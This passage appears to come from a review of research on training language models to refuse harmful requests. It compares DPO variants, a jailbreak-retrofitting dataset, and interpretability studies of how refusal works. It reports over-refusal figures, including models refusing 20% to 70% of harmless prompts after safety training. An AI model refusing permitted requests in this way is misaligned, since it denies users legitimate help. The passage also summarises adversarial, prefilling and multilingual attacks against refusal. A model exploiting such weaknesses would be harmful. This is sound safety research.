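In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, models with wider margins were safer. Their method sorts pairs from easiest to hardest by how closely the untrained model's answer resembles the safe answer. Training has three stages, each of which gradually adds harder pairs. After each stage, the current model becomes the new reference model. The method roughly tripled the total suppression of harmful text and widened the margin to about 2.5 times that of ordinary DPO.

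The two results conflict less than they seem to. Zhao, Wang and colleagues tracked margins during training, where a wide margin may only mean the model has memorised its pairs. Kumar and colleagues measured margins on held-out pairs, without the reference model, so a wide margin meant the preference had carried over to new examples.

Replacing the reference model also tests the claim that DPO's fading weight limits refusal. It returns every reward margin to zero and every gradient weight to 0.5. Averaged over the three models and three outside benchmarks, the rates of harmful answers were:

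| Training | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 23.5% |
| Three stages with new reference models, pairs shuffled within each stage | 19.1% |
| One stage, harder pairs added gradually | 13.9% |
| Both | 9.9% |

Renewing the weight may have helped, but gradually adding harder pairs helped more, even with a fixed reference model and an unchanged loss. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed at or near zero, and scores on two general benchmarks changed by at most about three points.

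### Refusing without reasoning

In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) suggest that refusal fails on disguised requests because models recognise surface signs of harm without working out why a request is harmful. To test this, they trained simple classifiers on the outputs of individual attention heads, the components that let a model combine information from different tokens. One set of classifiers distinguished safe from unsafe answers, and another distinguished true from false answers to reasoning questions.

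Hu and colleagues then disabled the 10% of attention heads in the first 11 layers that were most informative about reasoning. In Llama 2 7B Chat and a 7B Mistral model, the accuracy of the reasoning classifiers fell from just over 60% in the later layers to around 50%, which is chance, while the safety classifiers stayed close to 100%. They report that benchmark tests of the altered models also support the conclusion that refusal depends little on reasoning.

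The classifiers don't fully support that conclusion, because they can detect information in the network without showing that the model uses it to refuse. Safe and unsafe answers were also easy to tell apart from the earliest layers, so the result may not apply to disguised requests, where reasoning would matter most.

Hu and colleagues first fine-tune a model to write out its reasoning before answering. They found that about 15% of its remaining failures combined sound reasoning with an unsafe answer, or faulty reasoning with a safe one. Ordinary DPO treats the whole output as one answer and can't correct the two parts separately. Alignment-Weighted DPO (AW-DPO) computes a DPO loss for each part:

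AW-DPO loss = w₁ × loss on the reasoning + w₂ × loss on the final answer

A judge model scores how harmful the reasoning and the final answer are in each output, and each part's weight is proportional to the difference between its scores in the preferred and dispreferred outputs. If the dispreferred output's reasoning is 1 point more harmful and its final answer is 4 points more harmful, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, so training concentrates on the final answer.

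The table gives the percentage of harmful answers across adversarial tests of several kinds, and separately for prompts in other languages:

| Model | Reasoning SFT, all tests | DPO, all tests | AW-DPO, all tests | DPO, other languages | AW-DPO, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.6 | 9.1 | 3.4 | 26.4 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
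| Mistral 7B | 6.6 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 13.4 | 1.7 |

The largest gains were in other languages, where DPO's refusals had transferred poorly in two of the models. The DPO baseline was trained after safety SFT without written reasoning, so these gains combine the effects of the reasoning data and the weights. In a separate comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, AW-DPO did better than DPO on the same pairs, but the rates in the table leave little room for improvement on that model.

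Compared with reasoning SFT, AW-DPO changed general knowledge scores by about one point or less in three models and lowered Llama 3.2's by three points. These scores don't measure whether the models refused more harmless requests. General reasoning skill did not replace safety training, since two Phi-4 reasoning models did much worse on the same safety tests.

### Robustness from a few thousand pairs

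In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) obtained substantial gains with the ordinary DPO loss. Their dataset, Egida, expands 2,949 dangerous requests on 27 topics to 61,830 by adding adversarial wording. The test set uses different topics and styles of wording from the training set, although different variants from one family of styles appear in both.

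Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion. Each training pair combined an unsafe answer that the model itself had given with a preferred, safe answer from another model. The rate of harmful answers to unfamiliar adversarial prompts fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. Most of the gain came from the first 2,000 pairs, except in the smaller Qwen model, which kept improving steadily.

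The largest of these training runs would cost an estimated $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one, counting only the training itself. Across the whole project, training took 45 hours of running time and safety evaluation took 1,029.

The result contradicts the claim that DPO generalises poorly in all circumstances, but it has limits:

- **Existing safety training.** All four models had already been through their developers' own safety training, so the extra pairs may have extended refusals that the models had already learned.
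- **Model family.** After 1,000 pairs, the 8B Llama model was safer than the 72B Qwen model. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues could not explain the difference from the developers' published reports.
- **Over-refusal.** With nearly 4,000 pairs, the 70B Llama model refused more than 20% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench. In larger runs with added data, the 8B Llama model refused up to 70% of the hard subset after 50,000 pairs, while the 72B Qwen model's rate stayed stable.
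- **Measurement.** A classifier, Llama Guard 3, judged whether answers were safe. It agreed with human readers 78% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

Adding more preference pairs helped more than varying the topics and styles in the training data. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also advise against mixing safe requests into the data. That advice may suit a model that rarely refuses harmless requests, but following it leaves out the pairs that would penalise over-refusal.

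### What changes inside the model

Most of these studies infer how refusal works from a model's answers. Zhao, Cai and colleagues took more specific measurements, at each position in an answer. They found that DPO mainly changed the first few tokens, while SFT that included practice at refusing after a harmful opening changed later tokens more evenly. This would help explain DPO's weaker results on prefilling tests.

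Kumar and colleagues found that ordinary DPO also affected tokens well past the opening of an answer. Between positions 20 and 100, it lowered the log probability of each harmful token by 3.3 on average, making the token about 27 times less probable. Their staged method lowered it by 9.0, so the order of the pairs can strengthen the effect.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem looked for the components that produce refusal. They trained three base models with SFT on direct answers, SFT with written reasoning, and ORPO. Using activation patching, they replaced the activity of one component with its activity on another prompt and measured how refusal changed. They didn't train any of the models with DPO, so the results are only indirect evidence about it.

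In Llama 3.1 8B, the component with the largest effect after direct SFT was an attention head that worked against refusal. After ORPO, its effect was less than half as strong, and refusal depended on a wider set of components. The ORPO model gave harmful answers to 1.2% of adversarial StrongREJECT prompts, compared with 34.3% for direct SFT. This fits the idea that refusal is fragile when a few components control it. But in Gemma 2 9B, refusal was spread widely after both kinds of training, and the direct SFT model still gave harmful answers to 31.0% of the prompts, while the ORPO model gave none.

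In all three models, training on written reasoning produced a distinct direction in the network's activity that separates harmful from harmless prompts. The other two methods' directions were more similar to each other than to this one. The reasoning models also refused fewer harmless XSTest prompts than the direct SFT models, with rates of 42.8% against 59.6% for Llama, 0.8% against 36.0% for Gemma and 24.0% against 62.4% for Qwen3 8B. The gains were less consistent on WildJailbreak, a larger set of adversarial prompts, where the reasoning models still gave harmful answers 37% to 45% of the time.
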